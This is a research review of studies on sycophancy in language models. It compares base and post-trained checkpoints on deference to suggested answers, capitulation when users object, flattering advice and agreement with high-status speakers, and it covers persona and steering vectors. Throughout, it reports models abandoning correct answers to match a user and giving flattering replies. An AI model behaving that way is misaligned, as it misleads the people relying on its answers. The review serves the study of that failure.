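GPT-J shows that a base model can represent trust between characters, and the six steered assistants show that changing a model's internals can control how much it relies on a user. We don't know whether the two are connected. An assistant might apply the concept it learned from stories to its own user, or post-training might give it a separate habit of accepting what users say. We also don't know whether post-training makes models more trusting, because nobody has measured the same kind of reliance in the base versions of these assistants.

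The paired replies from Lasnier and colleagues offer a way to measure it. A base model may not answer as an assistant, but it assigns a probability to any text. A researcher could present each conversation as a plain transcript and calculate

log p(trusting reply) − log p(distrustful reply)

in both the base model and its post-trained version. She could then extract a trust direction from the user's last message in each, and test both directions in both models. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B would be good candidates because their base versions are public, and the Olmo 3 checkpoints would also show at which stage any change occurred.

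## Do models defer to authority before they are trained as assistants?

Deference is easier than trust to compare across versions of a model, because both a base model and its post-trained version can answer an exam question that has a professor's opinion added to it. In the most detailed comparison of this kind, by Yao and colleagues, the base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others, and post-training mostly kept that ranking. But the base models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, while their post-trained versions often did. Two later studies found a lot of this capitulation in base models too, so the result depends on how the user objects.

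### Thirteen checkpoints and 81 prompts per question

Yao and colleagues tested five lineages, each consisting of a base model and versions trained from it.

| Lineage | Checkpoints tested |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base, final |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, final |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base, final |
| Mistral-7B | Base, final |

Tülu 3 starts from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, so there are only four distinct base models. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a two-option set from an earlier study of sycophancy.

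Each model answered every question once with no suggestion, then twice with each of 40 suggestions, once naming the correct option and once naming a wrong one, for a total of 81 prompts per question. The suggestions varied in who was speaking, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. For example, the speaker who said or insisted that the answer was B could be a professor who specialised in the topic or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The user might think the answer was B, insist on it, or only hope so. One suggestion made no claim about which option was correct: "One of the listed options is B."

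The researchers measured the probability the models gave each letter immediately after "Answer:". They also let the models continue writing, and in nearly every test the written letter matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time. The main exception was the Mistral base model, which sometimes wrote no letter.

### Same push, different result

For each question and suggestion, Yao and colleagues calculated the model's lead, which they call the "gap", and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduced the lead. A flip requires a push at least as large as the lead, but such a push doesn't guarantee a flip because a third option may rank first.

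Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both choose A, and a professor suggests B. In both models, the suggestion raises the score for B by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A and B before | 50% and 20% | 96% and 2% |
| Lead before | 0.92 | 3.87 |
| Push | 2 | 2 |
| Lead after | −1.08 | 1.87 |
| Probability of A and B after | 22% and 65% | 85% and 13% |

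Only the base model flips to the professor's answer. If A had been wrong and the professor right, the post-trained model would have kept the wrong answer. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model keeps its answer when the suggestion is bad, or that it keeps its answer whatever the suggestion is.

The leads in the real models differed in the same way. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, depending on the lineage and the questions, but accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. Size made much less difference than training. In plain text, the median lead was 3.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 5.0 for the post-trained 8-billion-parameter version.

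The push from "I think the answer is B" varied much less than the lead. Within a model, the push changed by at most a factor of two or three between the questions with the smallest leads and those with the largest, while the lead grew several-fold. Most of the difference in flip rates between base and post-trained models therefore came from differences in their leads.

### Base models already rank their sources

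Yao and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and ranked suggestions of a wrong option by how strongly they pushed the model on average. They then picked ten comparisons between suggestions and checked whether each went in the same direction in a base model and its final version.

| Larger push | Smaller push | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| User insists, or is quite sure | User thinks the answer might be B | 2 |
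| User insists | Professor insists, or says | 2 |
| Professor or stranger says | The same person insists | 2 |
| Professor says, user thinks, or nobody in particular states | Option merely mentioned | 3 |
| Professor says | Unreliable stranger says | 1 |

Ten comparisons across five lineages and four sets of questions gave 200 cases, and the direction agreed in 196 of them. Seven of the comparisons agreed in every case. The cases are not independent, because the Llama base model counts twice and the same few suggestions recur, but agreement this close is hard to attribute to chance.

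The base models seem to have picked up some fine distinctions from human writing. A professor who "insisted" had less effect than one who "said", perhaps because writers tend to use *insisted* for disputed claims. When the user insisted, however, the effect was larger.

However, only one of the ten comparisons sets a credible source against an unreliable one, and the base models' preference in that comparison is modest. Much of the effect of any suggestion came from naming the option. Merely mentioning it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the user's insistence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar for short factual answers. It varied the user's disagreement separately from the answer the user named, and nearly all of the effect came from the named answer.

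A claim from the professor or the user pushed the base models toward an answer by about 1 more than a bare mention of that answer did. When the unreliable stranger claimed that the answer was B, the probability of B rose only about as much as it did after a neutral remark that B was on the list, so the base models did not yet give a claim less weight than a bare mention because its source had a bad record.

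Post-training changed the size of these differences, but the effect varied by family. In Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the extra push for a professor or the user grew to between 2 and 4, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. In Llama-3.1 and Tülu 3, it ended up about the same as in the base model, although at Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint the professor temporarily had no more effect than a mention. All the lineages began to discount the unreliable stranger to some extent. The discount was small in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but reached about 4 in the post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

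Larger models also gave the professor more weight relative to the user, even before post-training. The user's opinion had a push 0.5 larger than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and 0.5 smaller in the largest. Which of the two gets more weight can also depend on the prompt's format. The Olmo 2 base model gave the user more weight than the professor in plain text, but less when "User:" and "Assistant:" labels marked the speakers. This suggests that presenting a model as an assistant can change whom it defers to without further training.

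### When the user objects

In the conversational test, the model answered the question and the user then replied. All models, including the base models, received these conversations in a chat template. The Olmo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left three base models to measure.

One reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," gave no reason and named no alternative. After it, the base models dropped a correct answer at most 20% of the time at every level of certainty, except for Qwen2.5 on the two fifths of questions where it was least certain. On the fifth where they were most certain, the models almost never dropped a correct answer.

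The post-trained models abandoned correct answers more often than their base models at every level of certainty. On the questions with the smallest leads, they abandoned more than half of their correct answers, and Llama-3.1 abandoned nearly all of them. On the questions with the largest leads, they still abandoned between 6% and 52%, and only Mistral's rate fell to that of its base model.

Post-training does not have to produce this habit. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often an objection without content changed the answers of three post-trained models on MMLU questions that had passed several screening steps. The rate was 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. The screening makes these rates hard to compare with those of Yao and colleagues, but the differences between the models are large.

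Naming an alternative answer changed the models' answers far more often. The post-trained models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

| Model | Share of its firmest answers it gave up for the named alternative |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 SFT, DPO and final | All |
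| Llama-3.1 and Mistral, final | Nearly all |
| Tülu 3 SFT, DPO and final | A third to three quarters |
| Qwen2.5, final | About a quarter |
| Llama-3.1, base | About half |
| Mistral, base | None |

Yao and colleagues argue that a model is complying rather than weighing evidence if it gives up firm answers as readily as doubtful ones. Qwen2.5 was more selective. It almost always gave up its least certain answers, but it kept its firmest answers more often than its base model did. The Llama base model complicates a simple division between base and post-trained models, because it followed the user about half the time however strongly it favored its own answer.

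Capitulation also rose at different stages in different models. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often to a bare objection, and DPO then reduced the rate. In Olmo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce capitulation, which complicates the usual explanation that models capitulate because preference training rewards agreement.

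### How the dispute over sycophancy arose

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about where sycophancy comes from, and Yao and colleagues summarise the debate. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and instruction tuning increased it. But in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. That year, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Many researchers then attributed sycophancy to preference training.

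Much of the disagreement disappears once deference is separated from capitulation. The 2022 study tested deference by putting the user's opinion in the prompt, and Yao and colleagues found that base models respond to that opinion too. Studies that challenged finished assistants measured capitulation, which post-trained models showed much more than their base models. Researchers using different tests could easily reach opposite conclusions about "sycophancy".

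Studies still disagree about how readily base models give way. Gupta and colleagues (2026) put suggestions in the prompt and concluded that base models barely give way, but in that setting the base models of Yao and colleagues changed their answers more often than the firmer models trained from them. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers under a bare challenge about half the time. These results may differ partly because researchers use different methods to get a base model to hold a conversation.

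### Arguments instead of bare objections

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found even more capitulation in base models. They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on mathematical and medical questions. After each answer, GPT-5.5 wrote increasingly strong rebuttals, starting with a simple contradiction, then an argument, and finally a citation. Another model judged whether the tested model had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

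| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

On this measure, post-training made all three models less likely to give up a correct answer. The apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues is smallest for Tülu 3, because both teams tested the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The base model mostly kept its answer when the user only objected, but gave it up about half the time when the user named an alternative and 59% of the time after the rebuttals. An argument with a citation is also a reason to change an answer, even if the argument is wrong, so some of these changes may reflect poor judgement rather than a tendency to agree. Because the rates count changed answers, the fall after SFT could come solely from larger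 leads for the correct answer.

Both studies also found that preference training reduced capitulation in Tülu 3. It raised the rate slightly in Olmo 3, as it had in Olmo 2. In SmolLM3, an additional training stage between the base model and SFT lowered the rate to 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled it. Comparing only the base model with the SFT checkpoint would hide both changes.

Results for opinions differed from those for facts. When users described themselves and their beliefs before asking a question, the three base models sided with them 71% to 72% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for the final models. A neutral model would score 50%. In Olmo 3, the largest increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage that rewards answers a program can check. On requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts, a combined score for flattering or indirect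 replies rose from 41–53% in the base models to 74–87% in the final ones, mostly during SFT. Across the three kinds of test and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless traces sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B mainly to DPO. When the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint to imitate the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy in a particular model even if it is not the general source of the behaviour.

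### Planting the first answer

A base model may give way to a user because its first answer was little more than a guess. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, avoided this difference between checkpoints by writing the first answer themselves. They gave each model a short first-person story and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", presented as its own earlier answer. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark. Every story appeared with both verdicts, and the researchers subtracted the rate at which the verdict changed after the neutral remark from the rates after the other two replies.

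At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Without the correction, much of this instability would have been wrongly attributed to the user's influence.

Huang and Cai followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints and found that most already showed both deference and capitulation before post-training. The Olmo 3 7B base model deferred strongly even when the conversation contained no earlier verdict. Its probability of answering "wrong" was 84 percentage points higher when the user had called the action wrong than when the user had called it acceptable. From base to final model, the effect of an opposing opinion on the verdict typically changed by 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

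When deference increased depended on the training data. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion on a planted verdict rose from 24 to 59 points in the first 2,000 steps of the pretraining stage that introduces instructions. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, the effect was 10 points in the base model and 27 after supervised fine-tuning. What counts as "before post-training" therefore depends partly on where the developer put the instructions.

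These findings don't directly contradict those of Yao and colleagues. The planted verdict was often not one the model would have chosen, so in dropping it the model may have returned to the answer it would have given itself. With only two options, a user who rejects one also implies the other. This may matter a good deal, because the two-option questions were the only set where Yao and colleagues' base models did not reliably keep their answers under a bare objection. In Olmo 3 7B, "Are you sure?" on its own had almost no more effect than the neutral remark.

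Moral judgements are also easier to dispute than facts. When Huang and Cai repeated the test with true and false statements, their results for small models looked much more like those of Yao and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points an opposing opinion added to the chance that a model changed its answer. Every model was tested in its chat template.

| Base model | Base | Post-trained versions |
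|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 23 (Tülu 3), 37 (Meta), 31 (Hermes 3) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26 | 49 (Instruct), 56 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 25 | 29 (Instruct), 25 (Think) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23 | 15 (Tülu 3), 11 (Meta), 26 (Hermes 3) |

Post-training increased capitulation by 10 to 30 points in all five small models, but made little difference or reduced it in the five large ones. Yao and colleagues tested larger models only with suggestions in the prompt, so their conclusion about capitulation may hold mainly for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The larger models could also be keeping their answers because those answers had gained a bigger lead over the alternatives. Changes in probability of this kind cannot rule that out.

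Post-training changed which questions models capitulated on, even where the overall amount of capitulation stayed the same. In one story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, but an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint could predict the stories on which a final model would give way to a stated opinion, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. For six Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, using the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. Models may inherit a ranking of sources from their base model, but not the specific questions on which they give way.

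### What one token can miss

Yao and colleagues take every measurement from a single answer letter. They checked that the model does write that letter, but not whether it would reach the same answer after reasoning it through. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that this matters. When models had no room to finish their reasoning, those that caved in more also corrected more of their own mistakes, as if both came from one tendency to change the answer. With longer replies, the two no longer went together, and self-correction became the larger effect. Some of the capitulation in a one-letter test may therefore be the model reconsidering its answer, but doing it badly.

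Longer replies don't remove the problem, since the models in Yang and colleagues' study wrote full answers and still abandoned many correct ones. Longer conversations may make it worse. Yao and colleagues tested only one objection per conversation, but they cite other work in which repeated objections overturned more answers. They also didn't test models that reason before answering.

### Principals, teachers and other unequal pairs

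Rank can also influence what a model does when it plays a person in a hierarchy. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) had post-trained models play both parts in conversations between characters of different rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. One character tried to persuade the other to change a preference, or asked for something unsafe. GPT-5 judged the outcome, and people agreed with its judgements in roughly 80% of cases.

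In all six models, the higher-ranking character was more persuasive. With Qwen2.5-7B, persuasion succeeded 30.9% of the time when the superior spoke and 25.0% when the subordinate did. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2% and 15.7%. Unsafe requests also succeeded somewhat more often when they came from a superior.

Vijjini and colleagues compared SFT and DPO versions of two models to test the effect of preference training. The table shows how many percentage points more often the superior succeeded.

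| Model | Persuasion, SFT → DPO | Unsafe requests, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.4 → 3.8 | 3.6 → 3.4 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 2.7 → 2.9 | 1.4 → 0.6 |

None of these changes was significant. The researchers infer that the status effects come mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself, but they tested no base model, so SFT could equally have produced them. A base model can continue a dialogue between a principal and a teacher without assistant training, so running the same conversations on the base versions of Mistral and Olmo 2 would show whether the effect of rank existed before SFT. However, a model that can write a convincing deferential teacher does not necessarily defer to its own user.

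## Is the internal direction for giving way inherited or new?

Base models already respond to a user's opinion, so they might also contain the internal direction that makes an assistant give way to it. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that a sycophantic direction from near the start of pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only weak traces of a direction for giving way in most base models, and concluded that post-training largely shapes it.

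### An early direction for a sycophantic character

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait. Researchers usually find one by instructing an assistant to show the trait and then its opposite. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex instead. In one description he has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him", and in another he prides himself on his honesty. The model then continued a sentence about Alex, such as one where someone asks him whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend thinks.

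GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those scoring above 50 on both, averaged the activations over the words the model wrote, and subtracted the honest average from the sycophantic one. They repeated this at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

The first usable persona vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of training. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the representations may have formed earlier. The earliest public checkpoint of Apertus 8B, at 1.4% of training, already had persona vectors. Adding the sycophantic vector to an Olmo checkpoint raised the sycophancy score by up to 42.5 points. Random directions of the same length, and directions computed with shuffled labels, mostly lowered the score.

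Some of the early continuations make it doubtful that the vector represented sycophancy in particular. In one prompt, Alex's manager asks him about a new process that is clearly no improvement. The steered model at 21 billion tokens wrote about an office full of happy people who "loved him", and the judge gave this 79 out of 100. In another continuation, which scored 77, other people praise Alex. Alex doesn't tell anyone what they want to hear in either passage, so the vector may have partly represented approval and good cheer at this stage.

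The sycophancy vector also changed direction during pretraining. The earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. They could still steer the post-trained model, which is less surprising given how strongly the researchers applied them. For sycophancy in the Olmo checkpoints, the researchers added a vector half as long as the activation. At a cosine of 0.3, this still moves the activation by 15% of its length along the end-of-pretraining direction.

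Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the base model's vectors to the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 7B. SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. DPO reduced the effect of the sycophancy vector, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly further. They describe this as suppression, but they measured the effect as the steered score minus the unsteered one. If DPO made the unsteered replies more sycophantic, as Blank and colleagues found in the same model family, steering would have less room to raise the score.

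Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. Their steering results support a weaker claim, that the inherited direction can still produce the trait. They only added vectors, and a direction that works when added may not be the one the model relies on, as with refusal in Du and colleagues' SFT model. Their cosine similarities compare pretraining checkpoints with the finished base model, so they don't measure how much post-training changed the vector's direction.

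### Measuring the moment of choice

Gupta and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. One was a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is C". The others were an irrelevant argument for a wrong option, an irrelevant fact that pointed to one, worked examples with wrong answers, two kinds of worked examples with a misleading pattern, and an invented earlier reply in which the assistant had chosen the wrong option.

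They used only the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and recorded whether the cue made it switch to the wrong option (a flip) or it kept its answer. The direction for each cue is the average activation for flips minus the average for kept answers, both measured at the last token before the answer.

In all five post-trained models, these directions generalized to new questions. A direction computed on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting it from the activations restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

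Base models offered little to compare this with, because they rarely flipped. Four of the five had only 0.2% to 4% as many flips as their post-trained versions. But they also had fewer questions that counted, so a fairer measure is the share of flips among all flips and kept answers. The published counts give these rates:

| Model | All seven cues, base → post-trained | User's suggestion only, base → post-trained |
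|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% → 47% | 0.5% → 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% → 32% | 1.8% → 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% → 50% | 8.4% → 37% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 7.6% → 65% | 7.2% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% → 24% | 25% → 13% |

The gap remains large in the first four families, but the small number of questions is a reason for caution. In the test with the user's suggestion, only 412 questions counted for the Llama base model, compared with 2,648 for its post-trained version. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, since post-training raised accuracy only slightly on most of Yao and colleagues' questions. The base models may have responded poorly to the prompts, which ended with an instruction to reply with a single letter. A model that mostly chose the same letter, whatever the question, would sometimes be right and would almost never flip.

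The chat format alone probably isn't the cause. Yao and colleagues also ran their base models with the chat templates of the post-trained versions, and the models still deferred to suggestions. A breakdown of the base models' answers by letter would show whether they were answering the questions at all.

Qwen2.5-7B is the exception, since its base model flipped more often than its post-trained version. Its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may have taught the base model an assistant's habits. Gupta and colleagues mention this explanation but could not test it.

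They also followed Olmo 2 7B through its training stages. Here they counted flips among all the questions the model knew, including those where it switched to a third option. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The SFT directions already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones and detected flips just as well. In this family, then, the main change came before preference optimisation.

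### Borrowing the assistant's labels

A base model that almost never flips its answer provides too few flips to average. Gupta and colleagues therefore labelled prompts by whether the post-trained model had flipped or kept its answer. They then gave the same prompts to the base model and tested whether its activations could distinguish the two groups.

Such a probe could succeed merely by detecting difficult questions, since the post-trained model is more likely to flip on those. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the cue removed from every prompt. If the AUROC is 0.60 with the cue and 0.55 without it, only the difference of 0.05 can come from the cue.

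In the four base models other than Qwen, the direction for giving way beat random directions by an average of 0.01 to 0.09. The difference was statistically significant in Llama, Gemma and Olmo 2, but not in Mistral. In post-trained models, the directions beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the signal three- to fivefold.

The two figures measure different things, however. The base models' figure excludes the effect of question difficulty, while the post-trained models' figure includes it. The AUROCs for individual cues, averaged over the four families, allow a more even comparison:

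| Cue | Post-trained, with cue | Base, with cue | Base, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Examples with wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Examples with a misleading pattern | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Invented earlier reply | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

For the user's suggestion, the base models are 0.20 above chance and the post-trained models are 0.33 above, so the base models already have about three fifths of the signal. The cue accounts for 0.17 of the base models' 0.20, but it adds nothing for the invented earlier reply. Base models therefore show the clearest trace of the signal for the user's suggestion, which is the case closest to deference.

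Qwen also shows that the borrowed labels can miss a direction for giving way that a base model does have. Its base model gives way more often than its post-trained version and has its own direction that works for steering, yet the label test gave −0.03, which is no signal. The test measures whether a base model's activations predict *which questions* its descendant will flip on, so a base model that gives way on different questions can fail it despite having a working direction. The small differences in the other four families therefore can't show that those base models lack such a direction.

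Huang and Cai found similar weak evidence of inheritance with their moral stories. They first used each base model's answers to predict where its descendants would give way. Adding the base model's activations removed a further 7% of the error for the Olmo 3 7B models, and 17% to 18% for the Olmo 3 32B models and a Llama-3.1-8B descendant. Activations from unrelated models also reduced the error, with maximum reductions of 3% to 11%, so some of this information is about the stories rather than anything inherited.

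They also tested five versions of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping SFT and DPO. In these, the base model's pattern of giving way removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error, much more than in the models trained with SFT and DPO. This agrees with the Olmo 2 result that much of the rewriting happens during SFT, although skipping DPO may also have contributed to the difference.

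### What does a cosine of 0.04 to 0.10 mean?

Gupta and colleagues also compared the base model's direction with the post-trained model's. The average cosine similarity was 0.04 to 0.10 in four model families and 0.19 in Qwen.

Each vector joins the activations from all layers end to end, which for Llama gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.003 (1/√131,072), so even 0.04 is about 14 times the chance level.

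But real activations don't spread evenly over all those dimensions. In Gemma 2, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found cosines of about 0.99 between the raw activations for entirely different situations. Subtracting one average from another removes what all the activations share, but the remaining variation may still lie mostly along a limited number of axes. If axis i carries a share pᵢ of that variation, two directions drawn at random from it have a typical cosine of about

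√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If activations vary equally along n axes, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.04 for 625 axes and 0.10 for 100. If the activations vary mainly along a few hundred axes, a single cosine of this size could easily arise by chance. But random cosines are negative as often as positive, so the positive averages in all five families suggest some overlap.

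That overlap may not concern giving way, because the researchers used the same prompts and labels in both models. If two models had identical activations, their directions would have a cosine of 1 even if the labels were random. For a fair baseline, the researchers could shuffle the labels once, use the shuffled labels in both models, and compute the cosine again. If the result were also about 0.07, the observed overlap would not be evidence that the models share anything specific to flips.

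Joining the layers can also hide agreement. Suppose the two models' directions have a cosine of 0.5 at a middle layer, where both have length 1, and 0 at a late layer, where both have length 4. The joined directions then have a cosine of 0.5 / (1 + 16), or about 0.03. In the post-trained models, the signal peaks between 55% and 74% of the way through the network, so cosines from those layers would be more informative.

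Other cosines from the same study help to put the figures in proportion:

| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2, SFT and final model | 0.83 |
| Post-trained Llama, same cue on different question sets | 0.47 |
| Post-trained Llama, different cues | 0.07 |
| Base and post-trained versions, four families | 0.04 to 0.10 |

So the base and post-trained directions are about as far apart as the directions for two different cues within post-trained Llama. This is good evidence that the state just before the answer changed a lot, but not that the change was specific to giving way. A direction for the subject of the question might have turned just as far at the same token.

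### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies have no model in common, and their directions contrast different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it wrote about a flatterer and subtracted those for an honest person, which leaves whatever distinguishes the two characters. Gupta and colleagues contrasted cases where the assistant changed its answer with cases where it kept it, both after the same kind of cue. Anything the model represents equally in both, such as the fact that the user has suggested an answer, largely cancels out, leaving whatever separates the questions on which the assistant gave way from those on which it didn't.

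A base model could therefore have the first direction without the second. It must represent how flatterers talk to predict stories about them, but it can do this without giving way to users itself. Both results could be correct if post-training keeps the concept of a sycophantic person but changes how strongly a user's suggestion affects the assistant's own answer.

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) provides some evidence that post-training changes how a model uses a direction inherited from the base model. It took a feature for addressivity, roughly how much a text is directed at a particular listener, from the base model's activations and used it to steer both the base and post-trained models. In two model families and on two datasets, steering increased sycophantic answers more in the post-trained model. Post-trained models might respond more strongly to steering in general, so it would help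 to know whether an unrelated feature shows the same difference.

A researcher could test directly whether the direction is inherited by computing the sycophantic persona vector in the base Olmo 3 7B model. They would then remove that vector from the post-trained model while it answers questions that include a user's suggestion. If the model switched to the suggested answer much less often, the inherited vector would be part of the mechanism. If it kept switching, the model could represent flattery and still defer by other means.

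### Do models represent a speaker's rank?

Researchers disagree even about whether finished assistants represent deference to rank. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Truth Is Overridden* that they don't. They put a wrong opinion before exam questions and had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. The seven models agreed with an opinion given without any claim of expertise 63.7% of the time on average, and the claimed expertise hardly mattered.

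Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that the rank of a hint's source strongly affected models' answers. They added hints to medical exam questions, such as a statement that a board-certified physician thought the answer was B. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from the physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect.

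Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the design of the earlier study. It described levels of skill rather than recognised professional ranks, and the expert's field often didn't match the question. The expert also spoke in the first person, and any user can claim to be a professor.

The earlier study's own figures support the last point. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with third-person wording, in which "a professor" rather than "I" holds the opinion. They used this to show that models agree less with third parties, but the figures also show that expertise starts to matter:

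| Model | Agreement, first person, beginner → expert | Agreement, third person, beginner → expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 49% → 46% | 24% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 43% → 40% | 23% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 63% → 62% | 40% → 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, post-trained | 78% → 78% | 51% → 61% |
| Pythia 6.9B, base | 51% → 58% | 46% → 48% |
| OPT 6.7B, base | 65% → 64% | 43% → 43% |
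| Falcon 7B, base | 91% → 88% | 77% → 71% |

In the third person, all four post-trained models agreed with the expert 6 to 11 percentage points more often than with the beginner, while the three base models showed no consistent preference. This difference may not be an effect of post-training, because the base models are older and come from other families. The newer base models that Yao and colleagues tested already gave a professor more weight than an unreliable stranger.

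The internal evidence against a representation of rank is also weak. Wang and colleagues reduced Llama's final-layer activations to their main axes of variation and compared the averages for each kind of user. The averages for the three levels of expertise pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.997, while the average for the plain opinion pointed almost exactly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.96 to −0.998. But this method first subtracts the overall average, so if three groups lie close together, the fourth has to lie on the other side of zero. The expertise prompts also open with a sentence about the user that the plain prompt lacks. That difference could easily dominate the main axes and leave differences between levels of expertise on smaller ones. A probe trained to tell experts from beginners would be a more direct test.

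Joswin and colleagues found differences between ranks inside the models. For each question, they subtracted the model's activation without a hint from its activation with one, then averaged the differences for each rank. The three lower ranks had similar average vectors, while the physician's was longer and pointed in a somewhat different direction. Its cosine similarity with the first-year student's was 0.57 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen3.

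Adding the average hint vector to activations from questions without a hint changed at most 7% of answers to the suggested option, about as many as adding a random vector. The vectors for individual questions changed 63% to 82%. The researchers conclude that the models have no general "trust more" direction that someone could remove. A simpler explanation may account for part of the gap. A vector taken from a question with a hint for B can carry the answer B itself, and averaging over hints for A, B, C and D would cancel the letters out.

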